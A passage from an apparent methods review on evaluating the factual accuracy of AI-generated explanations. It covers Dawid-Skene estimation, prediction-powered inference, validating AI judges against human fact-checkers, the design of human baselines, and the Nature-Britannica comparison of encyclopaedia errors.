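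With three or more judges, their pattern of verdicts can reveal sensitivity and specificity separately. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. It belongs to a family called latent-class models, because each item's true class is hidden ("latent"). For true and false claims, it works like this:

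1. Start with a guess at the truth of each claim, such as the majority verdict.
2. Treating those guesses as correct, calculate the share of false claims $\pi$ and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these figures to calculate the probability $w_i$ that each claim $i$ is false, given the verdicts $v_{im}$ of the judges $m$:

$$w_i = \frac{\pi \prod_m P(v_{im}\mid \text{false})}{\pi \prod_m P(v_{im}\mid \text{false}) + (1-\pi)\prod_m P(v_{im}\mid \text{true})}$$

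4. Recalculate $\pi$ and the error rates, counting each claim as $w_i$ of a false claim and $1-w_i$ of a true one. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures stop changing.

Suppose the algorithm has converged on the main example's figures for three judges. If all three flag a claim, the probability that it is false is 99%. That probability falls to 71% if two judges flag it and to 4.1% if only one does, which is barely higher than for a claim picked at random. A judge with a better record would count for more, whereas a majority vote gives every judge equal weight.

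This method needs at least three judges unless further information is available. Two judges produce four combinations of verdicts, but because their shares add up to 100%, only three are independent, too few to estimate five unknowns. Three judges give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, leaving none to test the model's assumptions. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to only two AI labellers, but took its starting values from 400 human labels and assumed in advance that the labellers were more often right than wrong. With so few labellers, such choices can largely determine the estimates.

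The main assumption, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, is that judges' verdicts are independent once we know whether the claim is true. The assumption fails when fact-checkers are misled by the same article. If three judges all accept the same invented quotation, the algorithm treats their agreement as strong evidence that the quotation is real and raises its estimate of their accuracy.

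Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested Dawid and Skene's method on nine AI judges that decided how one sentence related to another. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors were so similar that their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The method was right on 70.7% of items in one data set, against 72.0% for a simple majority vote, and on 89.5% in another, against 88.7%. People's errors seemed to overlap less than the models' but were still far from independent.

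*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which models each judge's ability and each item's difficulty. This helps when some claims are harder for every judge. GLAD still treats the remaining errors as independent, so it wouldn't solve the problem of the misleading article.

Where independence is plausible, though, the approach can estimate the accuracy of an automated system from the verdicts of less accurate people. Lehner did this with a simpler method based on the same idea. In simulations where the system was right 90% of the time and each person only 60%, the estimate still came out at about 90%. Scoring the system against one of those people would have given a much lower figure.

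### Many automated verdicts and a small human sample

An AI judge can check far more claims than people can, and a small human-checked sample can correct its errors. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Let $h$ be the share of claims that people mark false in a random sample, $a_S$ the share that the AI judge marks false in the same sample, and $a$ the share it marks false in all the other claims. The estimate is

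$$\hat p = h + \lambda\,(a - a_S)$$

where $\lambda$ determines how much weight the AI judge gets. At $\lambda = 0$ only the human verdicts count. At $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is the AI judge's overall rate plus the average difference between human and AI verdicts in the sample.

Say an AI judge with the main example's error rates marks 7.8% of 10,000 claims by the model as false. Fact-checkers review another 500 at random and find 18 false claims (3.6%), while the AI judge flags 34 of the 500 (6.8%). The judge flagged a smaller share of the sample than of the other claims, so the sample probably contains unusually few false claims, and the fact-checkers' estimate should go up. With $\lambda = 1$ it rises to 4.6%. The formula Fiedler gives for the most precise estimate puts $\lambda$ at about 0.37 here, which gives 4.0%.

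*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, however biased the AI judge is. A poor judge only reduces the amount of human work the method saves. Even the judge in this example doesn't save much, since with the best $\lambda$ the estimate from 500 human verdicts is about as precise as one from 680 human verdicts without the judge. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no such correction can save more than half of the human labels if the judge is no more capable than the model it assesses.

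Skipping the human sample is worse. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, confidence intervals computed by treating automated predictions as correct missed the true value. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adds that researchers who assume the predictions are correct when planning a study will overestimate their chance of detecting a real difference and therefore check too few claims.

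Prediction-powered inference fails if the human-checked claims aren't a random sample of the text under assessment. Suppose researchers checked only human-written claims, of which 2% are false and the AI judge flags 6.4%, and subtracted the 4.4-point difference from the 7.8% it flags in the model's text. With $\lambda = 1$, they would get 3.4% instead of the correct 4%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 4% because, as Lee and colleagues show, it requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, but not the share of false claims. For the same reason, a set of planted claims that is mostly false can supply the error rates for Rogan-Gladen but can't serve as the sample for prediction-powered inference. If the judge treats human and model text differently, a separate random sample from each keeps the prediction-powered estimate valid without requiring estimates of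 the judge's error rates.

Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If the fact-checkers who check the 500 claims miss a quarter of the false ones and reject 5% of the true ones, prediction-powered inference will give an error rate of about 7.8% when the true rate is 4%, and a larger sample will only make the wrong figure more precise. Having two independent fact-checkers, a referee and plenty of time therefore matters most for these 500 claims.

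## Automated judges calibrated on human verdicts

Two fact-checkers and a referee can handle 500 claims, but large evaluations produce far more. In the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), chatbots made 466,769 checkable claims while trying to change people's minds about political issues. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), doctors needed an average of six minutes to check one fact from a medical conclusion. At that pace, checking the chatbots' claims once would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work. Both teams therefore had a model judge the claims and tested it against a small set of human verdicts, as Wilde and colleagues did for NewsBench.

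### Extraction, evidence and verdict

A model first extracts the claims. Jung and colleagues had GPT-5.1 split each sentence into facts and replace words like "it" with what they refer to. A smaller model then filled in missing conditions and removed irrelevant or repeated facts. Using the smaller model for these steps cut the cost from $0.35 to $0.13 per conclusion. Two doctors checked 469 extracted facts and found 96.4% faithful to the source sentence. But about one sentence in ten still produced redundant facts, so the same statement could count twice in the score.

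The judge then needs evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. Jung and colleagues gave their judge a fixed document, a Cochrane review, which collects and weighs the studies on one medical question. A check against a fixed document is easier to repeat, because web search results change over time.

Finally, the judge gives a verdict. In the persuasion study this was a score from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links. In the health study, the judge labelled each fact in an AI-written conclusion "supported", "contradicted" or "not supported". If $s$ is the share of supported facts and $c$ the share of contradicted ones, Jung and colleagues calculate precision as

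$$P = s\,(1-c)$$

A text with 60% supported and 10% contradicted facts gets 0.54 instead of the usual 0.60, so these figures aren't directly comparable with factual precision in other studies.

### Two fact-checkers and 198 messages

Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to test their system on 198 messages. The fact-checkers counted the checkable claims in each message and scored its accuracy from 0 to 100. The table shows how closely the results correlated, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly.

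| | Number of claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker A and the AI | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Fact-checker B and the AI | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Average of A and B, and the AI | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Fact-checkers A and B | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The AI judge agreed with each of the two fact-checkers on accuracy at least as closely as they agreed with each other. This is a good result for the judge, but the fact-checkers' agreement was a fairly low standard to meet. They didn't agree very closely even on how many claims a message contained.

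The researchers chose the messages so that the judge's accuracy scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100. This was sensible because a random sample would have included few low-scoring messages on which to test the judge. But a wide spread also raises the correlation, because it is easier to tell a very inaccurate message from a very accurate one than to rank two fairly good ones. If the judge's scores for ordinary messages varied half as much and the disagreements stayed the same size, the correlation would fall from 0.84 to about 0.61.

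All 198 messages also came from one chatbot, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while the study used the judge to compare many. It found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a 12.5-point lower share of claims rated accurate than the August version, and made roughly three times as many claims per conversation. If more of these claims were obscure, and the judge gave low scores to claims it couldn't find, the true difference in accuracy would be smaller. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the fact-checkers would have to score the newer version's messages to find out.

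Other researchers may then reuse the validation for models that differ even more from the original one. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also relies on the correlation of 0.84 to support its AI judge, but its chatbot ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, a much newer model. The chatbot was instructed to concentrate on information that users were unlikely to know, which is probably harder to check than familiar facts.

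### Two doctors and the Alternative Annotator Test

Jung and colleagues had two doctors label 129 facts for precision (whether the review supports a fact in the AI's conclusion) and 119 for recall (whether the AI's conclusion covers a fact in the review's conclusion). A third doctor settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa between the first two doctors was 0.519 for precision and 0.658 for recall. The AI judge, GPT-5.4 mini, had an average kappa with those two doctors of 0.512 for precision and 0.695 for recall, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

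Against the settled labels, the judge's F1, averaged over the possible labels, was 0.837 for precision and 0.868 for recall. The first two doctors' verdicts matched those labels on average about 85% of the time for precision and 92% for recall, assuming the third doctor always sided with one of them. F1 and the share of matching labels aren't quite the same measure, but the judge seems to have been about level with the doctors on precision and slightly behind on recall. The doctors had an advantage because the labels came from their own verdicts. The judge also had one, because the researchers picked its model, prompt and settings by their results on the same facts.

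The judge also passed the Alternative Annotator Test, a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. It works like this:

1. Leave out one annotator and treat the others' verdicts as the standard.
2. For each fact, check whether the model or the left-out annotator comes closer to that standard. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of facts on which the model did at least as well as the person, $\rho_M$, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model, $\rho_H$. The model wins if a significance test shows that $\rho_M > \rho_H - \varepsilon$. The margin $\varepsilon$, which the researchers choose, allows for the model being cheaper and faster.
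4. Repeat this for every annotator. The winning rate is the share of annotators against whom the model wins, and a rate of at least 0.5 is a pass.

GPT-5.4 mini had a winning rate of 1.0 on both tasks, but because of the margin, this doesn't mean it was better than every doctor. The published agreement figures for recall are consistent with a set of 113 facts (the 119 minus six the researchers set aside as prompt examples). The judge and both doctors gave the same verdict on 87 of these. The judge was the only one to differ on 7, doctor A on 6 and doctor B on 13.

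Suppose the test used only these two doctors. With doctor B left out, the judge matched doctor A on 13 facts where B didn't, and B matched A on 7 where the judge didn't. With doctor A left out, the corresponding counts were 6 and 7, so the judge could win against doctor A only if the margin were at least about six percentage points. A winning rate of 1.0 is good evidence that the judge wasn't much worse than either doctor, but it doesn't show that the judge was as good as both.

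Even a fairly good judge can distort results about whole texts. Jung and colleagues report that 56.3% of Google's AI Overviews contained at least one fact that contradicted the Cochrane review. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of facts as contradicted, and its errors are independent, 38% of texts with 24 facts will appear to contain a contradiction even if none of them does. The doctors' sample included only 110 facts that weren't contradicted, too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 3%.

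The average scores are more robust. With the Cochrane reviews blocked, the best system in the main comparison had an F1 of 0.337, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411. The reviews' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers. The automated scoring therefore takes about 0.05 off an answer that should score 1, which is far too little to explain the AI systems' low scores. Some of the systems' claims that the reviews don't support may still be true, since a review doesn't cover everything.

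### When people and the judge read the same snippets

A judge can also agree with people because both relied on the same evidence. Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared two automated metrics with human verdicts on 958 claims from AI-written scientific paragraphs. VeriScore, which searches the web, had a kappa of 0.27 with the human verdicts, while OpenFActScore, which used a survey paper on the topic, had only 0.05. The human annotators' kappa with each other was 0.30, so VeriScore seems almost as good as another person.

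However, the annotators relied mainly on the same search snippets that VeriScore had used, although they also had the survey paper. This favoured VeriScore in the comparison, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues warn that its higher agreement with the annotators may reflect shared evidence rather than better verdicts. Some of the snippets came from social media, so they weren't always reliable.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an AI judge's search returns misleading snippets for a fifth of the claims. The judge goes by the snippets but misreads one in ten, so it is right on 90% of the ordinary claims and 10% of the misleading ones, or 74% overall. Now three sets of verdicts are possible:

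| | Share of correct verdicts | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 74% | |
| People who use the judge's snippets and misread as often | 74% | 82% |
| People who search for themselves and are right on 90% of all claims | 90% | 69% |

The judge is equally accurate in both comparisons, but it appears less accurate when the human verdicts are better. Researchers can measure this effect by having people find their own evidence for a random half of the validation sample and use the judge's evidence for the other half.

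Shared evidence is less of a problem in the health study because the doctors and the judge have to read the same review to decide whether it supports a fact. But their agreement shows only that the judge reads the review much as a doctor would. If the review is wrong, both will accept the same false statement.

### Where to cut a score from 0 to 100

Researchers who score claims from 0 to 100 need a cut-off before they can report an error rate. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, which gave an error rate of 19%. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues set the cut-off at 40, so a claim scoring 45 is an error under the first cut-off but not the second.

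A judge that finds no evidence either way may well give a score of 50, the middle of the scale, so the rule for classifying 50s can act as a hidden default verdict on undecided claims. Suppose 96% of a chatbot's claims score above 50 and another 2% score exactly 50. The error rate is 4% if a score of 50 counts as inaccurate and 2% if it counts as accurate. Counting 50s as accurate therefore halves the error rate, although accuracy rises only from 96% to 98%.

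The cut-off can also change how far apart two models seem to be. In the third persuasion experiment, claims by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an average score of 81.8, and 88.8% scored above 50. For Grok-3, the figures were 65.7 and 68.8%. Grok-3's average was 1.9 times as far from a perfect 100 as GPT-4o's, but its share of inaccurate claims was 2.8 times as high. GPT-4o ranks first on both measures, but a statement like "nearly three times as many errors" depends on the cut-off.

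A high correlation with fact-checkers can't justify a cut-off, because it doesn't show whether the judge's scores are too high or too low overall. To test a cut-off, people have to label individual claims as accurate or inaccurate, and researchers have to compare those labels with the judge's scores near the cut-off. Publishing the full distribution of scores, including how many are exactly 50, would let readers try other cut-offs.

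### When the model may be the better judge

Validating an AI judge against human verdicts works well as long as people are clearly more accurate than the judge. Suppose instead that people are right on 85% of true-or-false claims and the judge on 95%, with independent errors. They will agree on 81.5% of the claims, and a study that treats the human verdicts as correct will report that figure as the judge's accuracy. In the same study, a perfect judge would score 85%, and a judge that copied every human verdict, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

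This situation is already realistic. The AI judge that Jain and colleagues tested was more accurate than crowd workers, and many of the NewsBench judge's disputed verdicts proved right or defensible.

The correlations between three judges can give some idea of which is best. If their errors are unrelated, the AI judge's correlation with the true accuracy scores in the persuasion study is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r_{AJ}\,r_{BJ}}{r_{AB}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.69 \times 0.84}{0.67}} \approx 0.93$$

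where $r_{AJ}$ and $r_{BJ}$ are its correlations with the two fact-checkers and $r_{AB}$ is their correlation with each other. The same calculation gives about 0.74 for fact-checker A and 0.90 for fact-checker B, which would make the AI the best judge of the three by a small margin. But if fact-checker B and the AI had simply relied on the same search results, their shared mistakes would raise both of their estimates and lower A's. The calculation can't distinguish that from real skill.

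Comparing an AI judge with ordinary human verdicts can reveal that the judge is very inaccurate, or that it differs from people no more than they differ from each other. It can't show that the judge is more accurate than people, because the disagreement rate is the same whoever is wrong. To show that, researchers need to plant claims with known answers or carefully recheck cases where the judge and people agreed as well as those where they disagreed. Without either check, prediction-powered inference may shift a good judge's results towards less accurate human verdicts.

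## Designing the human baseline

To say whether a model does better or worse than people, researchers need to measure how well people do. This human baseline depends heavily on the test conditions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much, using 960 questions about pictures. A hundred people online chose between two answers to each question they were given. They saw the picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they saw the question either only after the picture or both before and after it.

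| Share of correct answers | Question only after the picture | Question also before the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Picture shown for as long as people liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Kang and colleagues gave the same questions to 20 models. Thirteen beat people in the hardest condition, but only six did in the easiest. Answering a question about a picture is very different from writing an explanation, so the 14-point range doesn't apply to explanations. But researchers who ask people to write explanations have even more conditions to choose.

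### Choices that raise or lower the human score

The first choice is who writes the human explanations. If asked why some lakes are green, a lay person may half remember something about algae. A lake scientist knows the mechanism but may write from memory, and a professional fact-checker may know little about lakes but will check every claim. Their explanations will probably differ in the share of false claims and in what they leave out. The right choice depends on what the chatbot is supposed to replace, such as a knowledgeable friend or an article by a specialist.

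The baseline also needs enough fact-checkers, because checking more claims from each one can't make up for having too few people. Suppose judges check thousands of claims from each of three fact-checkers and find false-claim rates of 2%, 4% and 9%. The average is 5%, but with only three people, the 95% confidence interval for fact-checkers in general runs from zero to about 14%.

Time limits can make careful work impossible. Doctors in the study by Jung and colleagues took an average of six minutes to check each fact. At that rate, checking an explanation with 30 claims would take three hours, and a writer with 20 minutes could check only three of them. Giving the model and the person equal time makes little sense, because a model may finish in seconds. It is more useful to give people the time they would have on the job and to report how long they took.

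The effect of pay is harder to assess. Jain and colleagues found that a bonus made little difference to crowd workers' verdicts, but those workers were judging sentences, not writing them. A fixed fee per text gives writers a reason to hurry, while a bonus for avoiding errors gives them a reason to write short, safe texts, which will have high factual precision but may explain very little.

Access to search tools can affect accuracy more than who the writer is. Si and colleagues found that crowd workers judged claims much better when given passages from Wikipedia. If only the person or only the chatbot can use a search engine, the other is therefore at a disadvantage.

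Researchers also have to decide whether people may use AI. If a writer asks a chatbot for a draft and corrects it, the study compares a model with a model plus an editor. That is reasonable to test, but it isn't a baseline for unaided people. Banning chatbots may not be enough to keep AI out of the baseline. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Google users can't opt out of the AI summaries above search results, and a summary appeared for 27 of 30 test questions. Writers who use Google will therefore read AI-written text unless the researchers hide it or choose another search engine.

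Having a second person review the work can also change the result. If 6% of a writer's claims are false and an editor corrects half of those, the human error rate falls to 3%, and a model with a 4% error rate goes from more accurate than the humans to less accurate. Full Fact has a second researcher review every article, so a baseline for published fact-checks should include that step. The model should then also get a second attempt. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improves its answer.

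A longer text is more likely to contain at least one false claim, even when the false-claim rate is the same. Using the same word limit for both authors removes most of this difference, but it may force one author to write in an unfamiliar way.

Researchers can report the average person's score, the best person's score or a pooled result. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a judge that was right 78% of the time would have beaten the average crowd worker but lost to the majority vote. Explanations can't be pooled by a vote, but several people can write one together.

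Using the best-scoring writer as the baseline is risky if researchers pick that writer using the same texts they report on. Suppose ten equally good writers each produce 30 claims, and each claim has a 5% chance of being false. There is a 91% chance that at least one writer will make no false claims, purely by luck. To find out whether the top scorer is better than the others, researchers need to score new texts by the same writer.

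### Conditions for a fair comparison

For a fair comparison, the AI and the human fact-checker must answer the same questions and be able to use the same evidence. Researchers must extract the claims from their explanations in the same way and give them to the same judges, who shouldn't know who wrote what. The reference the judges use must also be independent of both the AI and the fact-checker.

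Comparing specialists and a model on the same questions requires a rule for skipped questions. If a specialist declines the ten hardest questions and the model answers them all, the specialist's average covers an easier set. Researchers can compare only the questions that both answered, or count any missing answer as a failure, but they have to apply the same rule to the specialists and the model.

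The same extraction procedure can be less accurate for some authors than others. A splitter that works well on a chatbot's short, regular sentences may drop a qualification from a specialist's long one, so people should check a sample of the extracted claims from each author.

Hiding who wrote each text is fairly easy when both texts have the same format. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes a test in which an expert and an AI system each wrote versions of answers with deliberate factual errors, at several levels of severity. Two evaluators saw the versions side by side without knowing their source and judged which better matched the intended level. They rated 85% of the pairs as ties. With ordinary explanations, a chatbot's style may reveal the source, so it's worth asking judges to guess who wrote each text. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, removing the names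 has not hidden the source.

The need for a reference that is independent of the human baseline is easier to overlook. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer, and the reference was the combined answer of human experts. Correct findings that the experts had missed would have counted against the models, so the researchers checked the differences by hand and separated the models' omissions and inventions from additions that the source papers supported. Scoring one of the experts against the combined answer would favor that expert, because part of the reference would be their own work.

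### Human biographies that came from Wikipedia

The best-known human baseline for factual precision does not meet this last condition. Min and colleagues first had human annotators evaluate three models, then used automated versions of FActScore to rank 12 models on biographies of 500 people. They added human-written biographies as a thirteenth entry and concluded that all the models were "substantially less factual than humans".

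FActScore took its human biographies from DBpedia, which publishes structured data extracted from Wikipedia. DBpedia's text about a person is normally the opening of that person's Wikipedia article. FActScore then checked each biography against Wikipedia, so the human biographies were largely copied from the source used to check them.

A text copied from Wikipedia should score 100% when checked against Wikipedia, even if Wikipedia is wrong. Min and colleagues make the same point about PerplexityAI, which they would have expected to get a perfect score if it had copied from the correct page. If the human biographies score less than 100%, the likely reasons are mistakes in splitting or checking the claims, or differences between versions of Wikipedia. The score can hardly reveal errors by the people who wrote the biographies, because if Wikipedia gives the wrong year of birth, the copy repeats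 it and passes.

This makes the human entry a useful test of the scoring system, like the Cochrane conclusions that Jung and colleagues submitted as answers. No person checked any of the 6,500 biographies in the FActScore ranking, and the two automated scorers could be very inaccurate. On the earlier biographies that people had checked, one scorer gave PerplexityAI 62% instead of 72%, and the other gave ChatGPT 65% instead of 58%. So the size of the gap between models and people is uncertain, even if we accept Wikipedia as the reference.

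GPT-4's biographies were also longer, with 61 facts on average compared with 29 in the human ones. GPT-4 scored 73% with one scorer and 60% with the other, so its biographies contained very roughly 36 to 44 supported facts and 16 to 24 unsupported ones on average. Even with a perfect score, the human biographies would average only 29 supported facts. A human biography was missing for 11% of the people, which the researchers treated as declining to answer. GPT-4 declined for about 12%, but not necessarily for the same people.

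The 2023 result shows that the models' biographies contained many statements that Wikipedia didn't support, but we can't infer from it how accurate a person would be at the same task. Wikipedia's volunteers can use any source, take as long as they want and correct each other for years, whereas most of the models wrote a single draft from memory.

The conclusion may still have been right for some human writers. Anyone who could read Wikipedia would have had to be quite careless to do as badly as ChatGPT, but somebody writing from memory about an obscure politician would probably have had nothing to say. To test this, researchers could have asked people to write new biographies under a time limit, with the same access to sources as the models, and had judges check the people's and the models' biographies against more than Wikipedia.

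### What reporting standards ask for

Readers can only spot problems like these if the researchers describe the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such a description should contain. It is a standard for tests of whether models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge, but most of it also applies to tests of explanations.

At a minimum, a report has to give the number of people, their qualifications, their scores, the time they were allowed and the resources they could use. For full credit, it must also explain:

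- how the researchers recruited people, including anything likely to bias the sample, such as taking every expert from one research group
- how uncertain the human score is, and how the human test differed from the model's
- how the researchers motivated people, how long a typical question actually took, and what went wrong

McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an invented study in which 15 experts had eight hours and full internet access, but no AI assistants. The experts earned $200 an hour, plus a bonus for high scores, and spent an average of seven and a half minutes on each question. This much detail lets a reader judge whether the experts had a fair chance. A weak human baseline makes a model look more dangerous than it is in tests of dangerous knowledge, and better than it is in tests of accuracy.

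Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) ask for much less in *BetterBench*, which scores AI benchmarks on 46 criteria, including human performance. A benchmark gets 15 points if its researchers report a human score and explain how they obtained it, including whether the people were average or expert. A score without an explanation gets 10 points, and a passing mention gets 5. The scoring rule doesn't specifically require researchers to report the time limit, pay or tools, so a benchmark could get full marks without the details readers most need.

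Many researchers don't meet even this lower standard. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of how well models answer questions about images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and 28 of those didn't say how many people took part. One paper gave a time limit and another gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell from the papers whether they were. Their audit covers only image tests, so studies of written explanations may be better or worse.

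Missing details about test conditions can make a human score impossible to reproduce. For V*, a test that involves finding small details in large images, the published human accuracy was 99%. People in the new study scored 61% at best on a sample of the questions. They had two answer options, so guessing would have given 50%, and they couldn't zoom in. If people in the original study could zoom in, that may explain much of the difference. The lower score would then reflect the screen more than human eyesight, much as a low score from a writer without a search engine is weak evidence of how well that person can research.

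### Objections to claims of superhuman performance

Poorly described baselines have already led to doubtful claims. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined tests of language understanding on which specialised models had overtaken people. One was SuperGLUE, where the best models beat the human baseline on six of the ten tasks.

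Comparisons between people and models have often scored them on different sets of questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the models answered every test question, while people answered only 100, about 3% of them. People scored 89.0%, and the best of the five leading models scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the human score runs from about 81% to 94%, so the model's lead could easily be due to chance.

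The human scores also came from different procedures. Most were majority votes, but one task averaged individual scores. On SQuAD1.1, a reading test, the researchers compared one person's answer with other people's, which probably understated human performance. They also advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one SuperGLUE task to $23.75 on others, and was unreported for some tasks. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the models' lead on the $3.60 task. This is plausible, but they did not compare those workers with better-paid ones on the same questions.

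Errors in the reference labels may lower human scores more than model scores. In one question about what affects changes in an object's motion, "mass of the object" was labeled true and "the object's mass" was labeled false. A careful person could match both labels only by accident, but a model trained on similar data may learn patterns in the labels that are unrelated to meaning.

At least one flaw favoured the humans. For six of the SuperGLUE tasks, only workers who scored at or above the median during training could take part, which excluded many of the weaker workers. Tedeschi and colleagues also accept that their objections don't show that people are better than the models, because showing that would also take a fair test. The models they discuss are long out of date, but a badly measured baseline is just as much of a problem when testing new ones.

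### Search engines and other models as the comparison

People who don't ask a chatbot will often use a search engine, so search results can be a more practical comparison than an expert's answer. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tried this comparison. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In one question of the second kind, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

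NPR checked only the answers' central claims against NewsGuard's fact-checks. The chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the story at all. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. By these measures, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

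The two rules for failure are not equivalent. A page with nine misleading links and one good one passes, although a reader may never open the good one. A page with no relevant links also passes, because it doesn't repeat the story. Since both of these outcomes favor search engines, the chatbots' better result is fairly convincing. The result for AI summaries is less clear because Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so the summaries and the links may have been tested on questions of different difficulty. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links.

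NPR's 30-question test of chatbots has no human baseline, because a search engine's list of links isn't an answer. Caulfield told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students got three quarters of such questions right using a traditional search engine. That is an expert's guess about how people would do. NPR could test it by giving students the same questions and scoring their answers by the same rules as the chatbots'.

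Other models are the cheapest comparison. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal leaves the reader uninformed but adds no false claim, so comparing false-claim rates could have shown a much smaller gap.

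McCaslin and colleagues accept comparisons with other models or with thresholds set by experts when a human baseline is impossible or uninformative, as long as the report explains why. They also warn that if each new model is compared only with the last one, readers can lose sight of how capable models have become in absolute terms. For accuracy, comparing only with other models can instead lead readers to overestimate a chatbot, because it may make fewer errors than every competitor and still make more than a fact-checker would.

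## What comparisons of model and human explanations have found

Few researchers have asked the same judges to rate explanations by both a model and people. Those who did followed a design older than language models. In December 2005, the journal Nature used it to compare science entries in Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, with entries in the Encyclopædia Britannica, which employs professional editors and commissions experts.

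### Errors in encyclopaedia entries

Nature's news staff sent 50 pairs of entries from Wikipedia and Britannica to scientists who specialised in each subject, without telling them which encyclopaedia an entry came from. In the 42 usable reviews, the scientists reported 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per entry. They found four serious errors in each encyclopaedia.

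Nature concluded that Wikipedia came close to Britannica, although it had about a third more errors. That gap is fairly uncertain. One pair of entries, on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, accounted for 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica. Without that pair, the totals are 143 and 115, a difference that could be due to chance even if errors occur independently. The totals also mix precision with recall, because an omission counts as much as a false statement. Nobody counted the claims in the entries, so we can't calculate the share that were false.

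Encyclopædia Britannica demanded a retraction. Its response, *Fatally Flawed* (2006), lists dozens of alleged errors that the company's editors rejected. One reviewer wanted "Crotona" as the name of an Italian town, but the US government's naming board prefers Britannica's spelling, "Crotone". Other reviewer criticisms concerned editorial choices, such as explaining the Haber-Bosch process in words without the chemical equation. Britannica's most serious complaint was about the texts that Nature sent to reviewers. The reviewer of the entry on lipids saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article. The "entry" on the aldol reaction combined passages from two articles with a linking phrase that Nature's staff had apparently written.

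In its reply, Nature (2006) admitted that it hadn't checked the reviewers' criticisms, but argued that mistaken ones would have affected both encyclopaedias alike because the reviewers didn't know which was which. That is a good defence of the gap between the two totals, but not of the percentage difference. If the reviewers had wrongly reported 50 errors in each encyclopaedia, the true totals would be 112 for Wikipedia and 73 for Britannica. The gap would still be 39, but Wikipedia would have 53% more errors than Britannica instead of 32% more, so correcting for equal numbers of mistaken criticisms would make Wikipedia look worse by comparison.

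Blinding doesn't resolve the complaint about excerpts, though, because a reviewer who sees only an introduction will report omissions whoever wrote it. Nature said it used excerpts from both encyclopaedias in a few cases to make the lengths comparable, but cutting a 6,000-word article to match a short one removes coverage that should have counted in its favour. Nature also didn't claim in its reply that the staff who turned the reviewers' comments into totals were blind to the source.

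### Citations in articles about genes

In *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia as the human baseline for WikiCrow, a system they had developed at the research organisation FutureHouse. WikiCrow searches for scientific papers and writes cited articles about human genes, taking about eight minutes and $4.48 per article.

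The researchers generated 240 articles on genes that already had a reasonably full Wikipedia article. They drew 375 statements from the 240 pairs of generated and Wikipedia articles and shuffled them. Experts who didn't know which kind of article each statement came from checked whether it had a citation and whether the citation supported it. After the researchers removed invalid statements, 340 remained.

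| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
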